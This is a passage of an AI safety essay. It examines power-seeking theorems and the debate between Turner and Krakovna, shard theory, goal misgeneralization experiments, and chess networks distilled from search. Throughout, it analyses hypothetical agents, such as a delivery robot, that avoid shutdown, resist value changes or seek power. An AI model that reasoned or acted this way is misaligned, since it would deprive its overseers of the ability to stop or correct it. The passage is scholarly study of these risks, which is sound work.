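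"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" (2022) speculates that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because part of what makes an algorithm good is that people can use it for many different tasks. The paper says that training an agent on a task was not yet dangerous at the time, because agents could not learn action sequences complex enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes. The theory suggests that once agents can do this, most reward settings will produce agents that seek power. The paper also speculates that capable agents may come to pursue goals represented inside the network, and that different rewards would instil different goals.

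They also list cases where the results give no cause for concern or do not apply. The agent's aims may match human interests, in which case its designers may even want it to protect itself. Its decisions may not be retargetable, or may be retargetable only over immediate actions and not over final outcomes. For example, suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it climbs down a ladder, which is one of five possible actions. An agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will choose one of the other four in most rearrangements of the rewards, so it usually dies. An agent that ranks the rooms and screens it can end up in can reach more of them by climbing down, so most rewards make the ladder the right choice.

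An argument for existential risk needs much more than this. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how four sets of power-seeking theorems, including this one, bear on that argument. Less is at stake with the delivery robot, and the theorem's conclusion would be enough if the theorem applied.

### Goals that fit the training data

Engineers train an agent until it behaves well rather than choosing its goal by shuffling reward values, and training excludes most rewards in most orbits. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the tendency to seek power persists among the remaining goals.

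They divide states into those the agent visits in training and those it does not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action in each training state is the best available. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level are both in the set. An agent that has learned to reach the end of the level runs past a coin placed elsewhere. The researchers assume that training leaves the agent with some goal from this set, though not necessarily the one its designers intended.

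Now the agent enters a state it never saw in training. One action is certain to lead to a terminal shutdown state, also unseen. Other actions lead to further unseen states, some of them recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. For example, a new wing might open next to the office building, and a technician at its door might ask the robot to power down. The robot can comply, or it can roll past him into one of nine parking bays and stay there indefinitely.

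The robot visits the shutdown state once. It can collect the reward of a bay many times, though later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of repeated visits depends on the discounted visit count

V = Σ_t γ^(t−1) · P(robot is in the bay at step t)

with t starting from 1. If the robot reaches the bay in one step and stays, V is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. A bay that takes longer to reach has a lower count, but at this discount V stays above 1 for any bay within 22 steps, and at γ = 0.99 for any bay within 459. The proof needs only a V greater than 1.

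Suppose the robot has learned a goal that assigns a reward of 6 to the shutdown state and 0.5 to each bay, and every bay is one step away. Parking is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than 6, so the robot powers down. If we swap the rewards of the shutdown state and one bay, parking in that bay is worth 6 × 10 = 60 and powering down is worth 0.5, so the robot rolls past the technician. The swap changes rewards only in states not seen in training, so according to Krakovna and Kramar the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one.

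There are nine bays and so nine swaps, each of which puts the high reward in a different place. Every goal that accepts shutdown thus has nine partners that avoid it. With n suitable recurrent states, at least

n/(n+1)

of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 9 in 10 for the new wing. (A goal that is indifferent, such as one that gives zero to everything, again counts towards the fraction.) As γ approaches 1, more of the reachable recurrent states qualify, and the bound rises with them.

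Even if all the assumptions hold, "nine in ten" is a lower bound on the true share, not an estimate for any particular robot. If a goal puts all its reward on one of the ten places, exactly one rearrangement in ten accepts shutdown, so the share equals the bound. If each place instead has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only when its reward is at least ten times that of every bay, which happens about once in ten billion draws.

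The researchers name six of these:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount factor is high.
- From the new state, the agent cannot get back to any state it saw in training.

They leave the listed assumptions for others to relax or check. Some are technical, but the ban on negative rewards matters to anyone who penalizes a robot for the time it takes. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step in any bay and 2 points once for powering down. Parking then totals −10, so the robot powers down. If we swap the penalties for powering down and one bay, powering down loses only 1 point and that bay loses 2 per step, so the robot still powers down. The proof therefore cannot pair this goal with a swapped version that favors parking. With penalties,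 stopping can be the better choice under most goals.

The argument also seems to need a condition missing from the list. Changing the rewards in unseen states keeps a goal compatible only if the agent could not have reached those states from its training states. For example, the corridor in the office building stays unseen if the planner always takes the detour, but it is one move away from the junction. If a goal placed 1,000 points in the corridor, the recorded detours would be mistakes and the goal would no longer be compatible. CoinRun avoids this problem because its levels are separate, and the new wing avoids it if the robot's training ended before the wing opened.

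### What changes when the agent is a student

Neither theorem concerns distillation, so what follows is an inference from them. The place to begin is with what the rewards can influence. Let D(θ) stand for everything that a planner with reward function θ records in the old building: its moves, its visit counts and the results of its runs. The planner's search never simulates the new wing. A permutation φ of the rewards in the wing therefore leaves the records as they were:

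D(φ·θ) = D(θ)

The student's training uses θ only through D(θ). If engineers train it twice, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, they get the same network both times, and so

f_student(A|φ·θ) = f_student(A|θ)

where A is powering down for the technician. Retargetability requires this choice to flip, and it can't. A student that powers down for one arrangement of the teacher's rewards does so for all ten, and a student that rolls past the technician also does so for all ten. With respect to these rewards, it is as stubborn as the agent that always walks into the ghost. The original planner, if engineers gave it a map of the new wing and let it search there, would avoid shutdown for at least nine of the ten arrangements.

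An engineer might try to make the robot safer by giving the planner a large reward for powering down on request in new places. This would change what the planner does there, but it would not affect the student unless some recorded runs contain such requests.

The corridor is different because the planner's simulations enter it even when the robot does not. Suppose a building has a corridor where someone always presses the button, and nine delivery points elsewhere. If a teacher's goal puts all its reward on one of these ten outcomes, nine out of ten possible teachers will avoid the corridor, and a student that fits the records will learn to avoid it too. Changing the teacher's goal changes the junction labels and therefore the student, so the planner and student together are retargetable over the outcomes that the search explores. The count therefore gives a reason to expect detours in the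 data under most of the teacher's possible goals. It has no bearing on whether the student extends those detours to a new wing, which is the original question.

The result for trained agents might still apply to the student. In Krakovna and Kramar's setting, θ is the goal the agent has learned, whatever the designers wanted. Suppose distillation gives the student a goal, the student pursues it in unfamiliar places by working out what serves it, and every goal that fits the records is equally likely. Then at least nine in ten such students would roll past the technician. The teacher's goal is only one of those that fit the records, so such a student could resist a shutdown that its teacher would have accepted.

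Only the student that runs its own search, of the four described in the first section, would meet these conditions. Memorised responses and local rules about stop buttons contain no goal to count. A general habit of staying in operation would also take the robot past the technician, but for a reason unrelated to how many goals favour it. If a distilled robot avoided shutdown in an unfamiliar place, that would therefore be weak evidence that the theorem explains its behaviour.

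Random behavior can look like resistance to shutdown. Suppose the robot has five possible moves at the door, and only standing still lets the technician switch it off. A student policy that learned no particular response might move at random and get away four times in five. If only one of the five moves led past the technician, the same policy would get away one time in five. How much it seemed to resist shutdown would depend on the layout of the doorway, as with the player on the ladder.

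### The dispute over learned goals

Krakovna also published the argument on an online forum, where Turner, whose theorem it builds on, objected in the comments. He did not dispute the proof, but he thought its assumptions were already known to describe trained policies badly in at least some ordinary reinforcement learning settings, so he did not accept them as simplifications that later work might relax. In the methods he had in mind, the reward is a signal that adjusts the network's weights. He argued that calling reward functions "goals" encourages people to think the trained network contains such a function and maximises it. His 2022 paper with Tadepalli already makes this point in a footnote.

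Krakovna agreed that learning a goal from the compatible set is a strong assumption. She said the result was about standard reinforcement learning and not meant for language models. She also thought utility functions remained the best available way to represent goals, and asked what Turner would put in their place. He offered no alternative and said his objection did not depend on having one.

A commenter named Daniel defended the result differently, arguing that a policy can be optimal for a reward function even if nobody can find a component of the network that represents that function. The agent only has to act consistently with some such function, he said. He compared this to momentum, which objects conserve even if someone labels them with the wrong figures. Krakovna agreed that the conclusion did not depend on an internal representation of reward, and proposed a looser wording.

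Turner replied that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour after the fact. He argued that an assumption about learning should instead make the observed behaviour likely in advance, and he cited a maze-solving network whose behaviour in new mazes would have been very unlikely if its goal had been chosen at random from those compatible with its training.

Daniel's point is correct, but it gives the theorem less help than it may seem to. A student that powers down at the door also acts consistently with some reward function, for instance one that rewards powering down. The existence of a fitting function therefore leaves both responses open, and the prediction rests entirely on the random draw. Suppose that training is k times as likely to produce a given goal that accepts shutdown as it is to produce any one of its nine partners. The share of students that accept shutdown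 can then be as high as

k/(k + 9)

which is 10% for k = 1, half for k = 9 and 90% for k = 81. Nobody has measured k for a distilled planner, and there is little reason to expect it to be near 1. Training prefers some functions to others for reasons that have nothing to do with counting, such as which features are easy for the network to compute.

A more specific reason for doubt is that the swaps assume the new wing's shutdown state is unrelated to anything in the old building, so its reward can take any value. A network that generalises will tend to treat similar things alike. Suppose the student's goal attaches a value to the feature "motors off" wherever it occurs, just as the items in Montezuma's Revenge keep their value from room to room. The value it learned in the old building then fixes the value of shutdown in the new wing, so the swapped goals are no longer available and the second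 condition for retargetability fails. If the student learned from the old records that "motors off" is bad, it will avoid shutdown in the new wing under every goal it could have learned. If the records include runs in which the planner gained by powering down on request, the student may comply with such requests in the new wing.

A planner's records come from a system that does maximise a reward, so learning a goal may be a compact way for a network to fit them. This makes a learned goal more plausible in a network trained on search than in many other networks, but it does little to support the assumption of an equal draw over goals.

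Later in the exchange, Krakovna argued that one can predict power-seeking without predicting the goal. She agreed that the compatible set does not let anyone foresee how a network will generalise, because its members imply different behaviour in nearly every respect in unseen states, but most of them imply avoiding shutdown. Turner accepted this and said that he had confused two terms from the paper's title, "predictive" and "probable". A notion of goals is predictive if it helps people anticipate behaviour in new situations, and probable if there is good reason to think that real systems will have such goals. He agreed that power-seeking is predictive given the assumptions, but denied that the assumptions make it probable.

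They did not settle whether the argument holds under a looser definition of goals. Krakovna suggested that an agent might learn several compatible goals and follow different ones in different situations, and that the compatible set could include goals for which the agent's training behaviour is not optimal. She thought neither change would matter as long as rearranging the unseen rewards keeps a goal within the set. The second change would suit distilled students, because a search with a limited budget makes mistakes, and a single recorded mistake could exclude the teacher's real goal if the set admitted only goals for which the behaviour is optimal. But this is the same closure condition that fails when a network values features wherever they occur. Turner did not think the results covered agents of this kind.

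He still expected such agents to show instrumental convergence and put a reasonably large probability on power-seeking, but he thought this argument gave no valid support for those views. He also wrote that he regretted each of the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both of his papers on it.

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, has also argued that training could produce power-seeking, without relying on counting goals. Training reinforces behaviour that completes tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining power. A system that completes such tasks will be repeatedly reinforced for power-seeking actions, and he sees a decent chance that the strengthened circuits will come to favour power for the system's own sake. In reply, gwern was not sure how this differed from ordinary instrumental convergence. The delivery robot's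 90-step detour would reveal the difference, since only a robot attached to staying on would take it. A distilled student receives no reward of its own, so any such attachment would have to come from copying the planner.

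## The shard account of how learned values form

Turner objected to the power-seeking theorem on the grounds that reward only adjusts a network's weights, and he saw no reason for this to install a reward function inside the network. By then, he and Quintin Pope had proposed an account of what reward does produce. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises their view that human values are influences on decisions, formed by past reinforcement and activated in particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. Their essay is about people, but *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, also applies the idea to AI models that learn by reinforcement. The AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023) introduces shard theory as a perspective based on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

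### From a reward to a shard

In CHAI's example, a person sees a friend smile and the brain's reward centre responds. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts come more easily on similar occasions, and over time they form a friendship shard.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that produced the action, for example a rule that starts a grabbing motion when rubbish appears near the centre of the camera's view. This works even if the robot has no representation of the button. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no trained inclination to press it, because training never strengthened a computation aimed at the button.

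One of the simplest algorithms of this kind is REINFORCE. After an action a in state s, it changes the weights by

Δθ = α · R · ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)

where α is a small constant and R is the reward that followed. The gradient is the direction of change that makes the action more probable in that state, and the reward sets how far the weights move in that direction. Weights that had no influence on the action stay as they were. Weights that also influence decisions elsewhere change those decisions too, so a shard that forms in one place becomes active in similar places. When two active shards favour different actions, the outcome depends on how strongly each one pushes.

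Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

Turner argues that training selects for agents that aim at anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for agents that aim at reward itself. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that heads for red objects does as well as one that heads for the goal. This is his answer to the common objection that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that aim at reward.

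### What copying a planner would strengthen

Turner limits his essay to model-free policy-gradient training, in which an agent learns from rewards without a model of its environment. A distilled student receives no reward, so applying the account to one is an inference.

The loss in expert iteration does something similar to reinforcement. For each recorded state, training moves the student's score for an action (the number that the network turns into a probability) in proportion to

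π_search(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)

If the student assigns the detour at the junction a probability of 0.5 and the search assigns it 0.97, the training signal is the difference, 0.47. Training strengthens whatever computations help the student predict the search's moves, and it stops when the probabilities match and the signal falls to zero. A tendency to keep options open therefore becomes a broad habit only if it keeps predicting the search's moves across many contexts with different local cues.

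A toy model shows how much the number of contexts can matter. Suppose the records cover K buildings equally, each with a stop hazard on the short route, and the planner always gives the detour 0.97. The student's preference for the detour, measured as log-odds, is the sum of two contributions. One comes from a cue found only in that building, such as its floor tiles. The other comes from a feature that all the hazards share. Each example strengthens one building's cue and the shared feature together, so the shared feature gets K times as much training as any single cue. Let the cue have strength 1 in the network's input and the shared feature strength s. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent leaves the shared feature with a fraction

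s²K / (1 + s²K)

of the total preference. The strength appears squared because it affects both how fast the weight grows and how much the weight then contributes. In a new building, where the old cues are missing, the student has only the shared feature to go on:

| Buildings in the records | Chance of detour in a new building, s = 1 | Chance of detour in a new building, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 51% |
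| 10 | 96% | 58% |
| 100 | 97% | 85% |

Training on one building is nearly enough when the shared feature is easy to see. When the feature is faint, a student trained on one building performs close to chance, and one trained on a hundred reaches only 85%. A real network has many more than two features and forms new ones as it trains, so the percentages themselves mean little.

The toy model also shows how a broad habit can fail to form. Suppose that in half the buildings a press is so unlikely that the planner takes the hazardous corridor, as confidently as it chooses its route in the other half. The training updates to the shared feature then cancel, and the policy relies only on local cues.

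Turner and gwern have argued about whether AlphaZero aims at reward. In gwern's view it does, because a deep enough tree search converges on the true reward and corrects the network's errors, so the network is only a cache for the search. Go programs were known for giving up territory when they were ahead to make a win more certain, since their reward did not depend on the margin of victory. Turner replied that a search which relies on a learned evaluation of positions may aim at something that had only correlated with reward in the past. He would agree with gwern if AlphaZero relied mostly on searching on the reward directly.

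A distilled student acts without the search, so nothing corrects its errors while it is in use. Even if gwern is right about AlphaZero, the student could keep a habit that the search would have prevented, such as taking the 90-step detour.

### Coins, corners and keys

Researchers have tested which of several equally successful rules an agent learns, though with reinforcement learning instead of distillation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on games from Procgen, which generates new levels so that agents cannot succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. In one game, CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the far right of the level generally ran past coins placed elsewhere.

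The CoinRun agents pursued the coin far more reliably once just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. If the delivery robot also needs variety in 2% of its training, that would be about 1,700 of its 83,000 runs, far more than the few chance confrontations in the records.

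In a maze game, an agent playing a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. After training, it went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The training rewards didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the training method. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same result in a simplified 5 × 5 maze without dead ends. It also warns that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so researchers have to measure preferences and abilities together.

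The experiment with keys and boxes comes closest to showing an instrumental heuristic, because keys are only useful for opening boxes. The agent collected more keys than it needed. Occasionally it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory, and spent the rest of the episode doing so while a box was still unopened. It kept collecting keys in new mazes, so it had learned more than a set of memorised moves. But it was responding to how keys looked, whether or not they were useful. A distilled robot could similarly learn to avoid things that look like stop buttons, including broken ones.

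Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it came across them more often than it earned rewards. This explanation applies less well to distillation, where the student gets a label in every recorded state. A student could acquire the habit more simply, from a planner whose own reward treats means as ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. If the robot's owners gave the planner points for every minute of operation, the planner might take the 90-step detour, and a student that did the same would be copying it correctly.

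A student that learns both a policy and a value estimate, as AlphaGo Zero's network does, may not act on its value estimate. In CoinRun, the agent's value estimates were highest next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When researchers made the wall permeable, the agent carried on to the right through it in all 114 cases. If its policy had followed the value estimates, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Engineers therefore can't rely on a student's value estimate for being switched off to predict whether it will avoid a stop button.

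### Inside the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, examined one of Langosco's maze networks. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained on 100,000 mazes in which the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Reaching the corner was not enough to earn the reward, because the mouse still had to find the cheese.

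The researchers then allowed the cheese to be anywhere in the maze. They excluded mazes with cheese in the old region and kept only those where the mouse had to choose at a fork between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model predicted whether it would do so from three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The model's accuracy averaged 82.4%, with over a third fewer errors than always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that context determines which one it pursues.

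Turner had proposed a test before the project began. If the network maximised discounted reward, the straight-line distance to the cheese should make no difference once the number of steps was accounted for. Shard theory suggested that cheese closer in a straight line would attract the mouse more strongly, even with the number of steps held fixed. The results showed this effect. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a longer online account, reports a similar analysis with four factors, which predicted the outcome in 83.3% of unseen mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "cheese".

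For the fourth factor, the team had expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese when the fork was far from the corner, since such a position looks less like the places where it had found cheese in training. With the other factors held fixed, the mouse was more likely to choose it, and the team say they do not fully understand why. The team also assumed at first that the network had two goals, the cheese and the corner, and treated other behaviour as exceptions. They later called this a mistake, since in some mazes the mouse went to neither.

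The successful prediction is evidence for shard theory, but not strong evidence. A convolutional network processes an image in small neighbouring patches, so straight-line distance might matter whatever kind of goals it has learned. The team also invited others to predict the results, and two respondents gave answers that didn't need a special theory of values. One expected the network to learn several algorithms at once, including a rule for reaching the corner first. The other expected it to go right in general and turn towards cheese nearby, because they thought this was the simplest algorithm, though this person had already talked to the team about the results.

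The interventions give more direct evidence about what is inside the network. The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 halfway through the network, whose activity follows the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. When the cheese in the second maze lay somewhere else, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it lay in the same place. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze, although some targets worked much better than others. Moving the cheese itself worked better than these edits, so the network must have other mechanisms for finding it.

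A commenter asked why the team described one of these channels as part of the network's motivation, when it might just encode where the cheese is. The steering result doesn't settle this, because a planner with the goal of reaching cheese would also go to the wrong place if someone altered its record of the cheese's position. The statistics on which goal the mouse pursues are better evidence for shards, because a wrong record of the position would not explain why the mouse sometimes leaves behind cheese that is only a few squares away.

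*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looks at the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels correspond to a direction of movement. When the cheese lies in the old 5 × 5 region, these channels point along the path to it. When it lies elsewhere, they often point towards the top right.

A similar test would work on the delivery robot. A planner facing the radio cut-off prefers any detour shorter than 79 steps, because a 79-step detour is worth the same as risking the atrium. Engineers could vary the detour's length and, separately, how close the cut-off appears to the robot's camera. A student that had learned the planner's calculation would switch near 79 steps however close the cut-off appeared. If the student had competing shards instead, it might switch at some other length, and at a different one when the cut-off was in full view. That student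 would not exactly match any row in the first section's table, because its aversion to being halted would be general but would vary with what it could see.

### What kind of thing a shard is

Krakovna asked Turner whether a shard is a policy, a utility function that applies only in certain contexts, or some other type of object. She found shard theory promising but could not tell what it claimed, and she thought it a bad sign that the clearest summary came from someone outside the team. Turner replied that an informal theory can still make testable predictions, as in the maze project. He agreed that the theory needed more precision and said the project had brought him closer to a mechanistic definition.

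One could try to write a definition down. For instance, the network's score for an action might be

score(a|s) = Σ_i g_i(s) · u_i(s,a)

where g_i(s) is how active shard i is in state s and u_i(s,a) is how strongly it favours action a. But this describes every possible policy, since a single shard that is always active can contain the whole network. To make predictions, the theory would also have to say which contexts activate a shard, given the history of training. Turner's maze prediction did this informally by assuming that cheese has more influence in contexts that resemble past successes.

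Another objection is that a single utility function might fit the maze results, without any need for shards. The team describes a candidate in which the mouse gains value on every turn according to how close it is to the corner, gains a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, discounts the future, and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. They doubt that such a function would hold up under closer analysis. They suspect that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which would make it inconsistent over time. If it does turn out to be consistent, they suspect that the function that fits it would be so contrived that shards would give a simpler description. But they say a clever utility function might still succeed.

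The choice between the two descriptions of the delivery robot matters only where they predict different behaviour. A utility function with a term for nearby stop buttons and a shard that responds to them may produce the same move in every building the robot ever enters.

ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, questions the analogy with people. The theory's emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make the values that people learn less local. If networks have similar influences, a student with a general concept of being halted might apply what it learned about one stop button to all of them, which would correspond to a large s in the toy model. Turner took a related view of language models in 2025. He had argued that a system would not learn to seek reward if it had no concept of reward early in training.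 He now accepts that a pretrained language model already has this concept when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen computations that use it. Similarly, a student that starts as a pretrained language model may already have a concept of shutdown, and could need far fewer examples to learn a broad habit.

### Shards combined with planning

A system with shards can also plan, so it might seek power without having a shard for staying in operation. Suppose the robot learns to value delivering parcels and can predict the results of its actions. A technician asks it to power down while ten parcels are still waiting. The robot predicts that none of them will arrive if it complies, so the delivery shard favours rolling past him. The shard would also favour getting around a radio cut-off or a locked door, even if neither had appeared in the records, because the robot can plan new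 ways to get the parcels delivered.

Turner uses this kind of reasoning to argue that an intelligent agent would avoid the reward button. An agent that has come to value putting rubbish away would foresee that pressing the button could change its values and so lead it to put away less rubbish. Pope remarks in a footnote to the essay that such an agent would probably still want to control the button, to prevent changes to its values that it would not endorse. He calls this convergent power-seeking, as opposed to reward-seeking.

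Other shards could oppose the plan. If the records often showed the planner deferring to people, the student might have a shard that favours doing what the technician asks. The robot would power down if this shard outweighed the one for deliveries. Leaving stop-button runs out of the training data would not remove the danger, because the student learns the delivery shard from ordinary deliveries.

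Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 against relying on shards to give an AI system the values its designers want. He was responding to Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds. Soares expected that rewarding simple diamond-related tasks would not teach a system to think well, and that the harder training needed for this would also reinforce many aims that have little to do with diamonds. The maze network mildly supports this worry, since even a simple game with a single reward produced goals that the researchers had trouble listing. It cannot test Soares's claims about highly capable systems, because the mouse shows no sign of reflecting on its goals or revising them.

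One commenter on the maze work predicted that, for agents at or even below human-level ability, treating them as pursuing consequences would give better forecasts than treating them as bundles of shards. The commenter asked whether the results would hold for DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on futures simulated with that model. Testing DreamerV3 would come closer to testing a distilled planner than the maze experiment did, because its policy also learns from simulated consequences and then acts without searching.

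## Chess, Go and planning networks trained on the output of search

The best-studied networks that learn from a search and then act without it are chess networks. Chess engines can label huge numbers of positions, and researchers can compare the network's move with the engine's in any position.

Results from these networks could support three different claims about a distilled student. It may generalise skill, performing well in situations missing from its data. It may look ahead, working out future moves internally before it picks one. It may also seek power, for example by keeping its options open or avoiding shutdown. Any of these could be true without the others. A delivery robot might cross an unfamiliar building by following signs, without looking ahead, or it might plan ten turns ahead and still power down when a technician asks. The experiments with chess and planning networks test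 skill and look-ahead but not power-seeking, although one of them uncovered a protective habit that is relevant to power-seeking.

### Playing strength without the search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues distilled Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through possible continuations. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess, containing about 530 million positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing.

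The students were transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each student was given a position and a move, and predicted Stockfish's estimate of the move. To play, it scored every legal move and picked the best, without simulating any replies. The largest student, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. A solution counted only if every move was right. Memorisation can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

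The same researchers also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method.

| Program | Elo with search | Elo of the network alone | Puzzles solved with search | Puzzles solved by the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 and its student | 2,711 | 2,299 | 99.8% | 95.4% |
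| AlphaZero (policy network) | 2,470 | 1,777 | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Leela Chess Zero (policy network) | 2,858 | 2,292 | 99.6% | 88.6% |

At 412 Elo points below Stockfish, the network trained on its output would score about 9 points in 100 games against it. Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between programs, which differ in their training and in how much of the game they are given. Still, all three networks keep a lot of skill without search, though they lose some. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points, but then doubling the size added only 40. The researchers do not know whether larger networks would close the gap.

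The form of the labels also matters. A 9-million-parameter network trained to predict a value for every legal move solved 83.3% of the test puzzles, while one of the same size trained to predict only Stockfish's preferred move solved 65.7%. Most of this difference seems to come from the amount of data, since each position has about 30 legal moves but only one best move. A robot trained only on its planner's chosen moves would have the same disadvantage.

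### Won games that the student fails to finish

On Lichess, the largest student reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, yet the students sometimes fail to finish games that they have all but won. Ruoss and colleagues trace this to the labels and to the students' lack of memory. Stockfish scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted each score x into a win percentage:

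win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · x))

They divided this scale into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin. A one-pawn advantage corresponds to 59%, and a five-pawn advantage to 86%. The top bin starts at 99.2%, or about 13 pawns, so all larger advantages share it. Every forced checkmate counts as 100%, however many moves it takes.

In one game, the smallest student passed over a checkmate in three moves and chose one in five. The longer plan would still win if the student carried it out, but it receives only the current position as input, so it may start a different winning plan on each move and complete none of them. A longer game also gives it more chances to blunder, and it can end up with a draw or even a loss.

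More games with the same labels wouldn't fix this, because the labels don't record which win is quicker. As a workaround, when the student scored its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish, its teacher, confirmed this, the program played the move Stockfish preferred. The Lichess ratings therefore include some help from search in won positions.

A delivery robot could have the same problem. If its training labels recorded only whether the parcel arrived, a 12-step detour and a 90-step detour would get the same label, and the robot might take either. An engineer who saw it take the longer one could conclude that it valued staying in operation, when it had never learned to prefer shorter routes.

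### Boards missing from the training data

Ordinary chess games soon reach positions that nobody has seen before, but most of these resemble positions in the training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a student on boards that differ much more. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on Stockfish's preferred moves from the same dataset, after removing about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn is promoted, so the student never saw a board with, say, three white queens in training.

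The network had to learn the rules from examples, because nothing stopped it from choosing an illegal move. Its moves were always legal on familiar kinds of board, 97.2% legal on boards with extra pieces, and 90.2% legal on deliberately absurd boards with up to 15 knights.

The student's ability to choose good moves carried over less well. It matched Stockfish's first choice in 56% of ordinary test positions, 30% of those with extra pieces, and 2% of the absurd ones. In puzzles with extra pieces, it did almost as well as in ordinary puzzles, matching Stockfish in 67.7% of them compared with 70.5%. The researchers think Stockfish's choice is easier to match in puzzles because each has a single clearly best move.

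The student also played in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, and on Lichess. In Chess960, the back-row pieces start in a random order. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything.

| Variant | Place among six players | Lichess rating | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | 1,550 | 99.92% |
| Chess960 | 5th | 1,571 | 99.36% |
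| Horde | 6th | 1,178 | 95.96% |

The student played clearly worse against Stockfish in Chess960 than in standard chess, but its rating hardly changed on Lichess, where it played people as well as bots. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that a random starting position does not weaken Stockfish, which searches from scratch in every position, whereas people also can't use the openings they have memorised. A robot running a distilled policy in an unfamiliar building might likewise seem competent compared with a human newcomer but poor compared with its own planner.

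The student's games as Black in Horde come closest to showing how an instrumental habit carries over. The student's input describes only the board, not the changed aim, and there was no enemy king to attack. It captured pieces anyway and won some games. (The paper's text gives 76 wins out of 250 as Black, but its table of results implies 45, with 76 the total for both colours.) The student had no training in Horde, so it must have learned to capture pieces in ordinary chess, where having more pieces helps with nearly any plan. But a local rule such as "take any undefended piece" would produce the same captures, and the student lost most of its games.

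### Disagreement and defeat among strong programs

As with the CoinRun agents, a student network's moves may not follow its value estimates, even when it plays well. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen et al., 2023) found many states in which AlphaZero's recommended move contradicted its estimate of who would win. The value estimates also generalised poorly, even though the policy played an optimal strategy. A modified training method reduced the disagreement by up to 76% and the generalisation error of the value estimates by up to 50%.

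Superhuman play does not guarantee competence in rare positions. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained opponents to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These opponents won most of their games against it, although human amateurs could beat them. A 2024 follow-up tested several defences, including further training on the losing positions, but newly trained opponents still found ways to win. Many of the new attacks were variants of the original attack.

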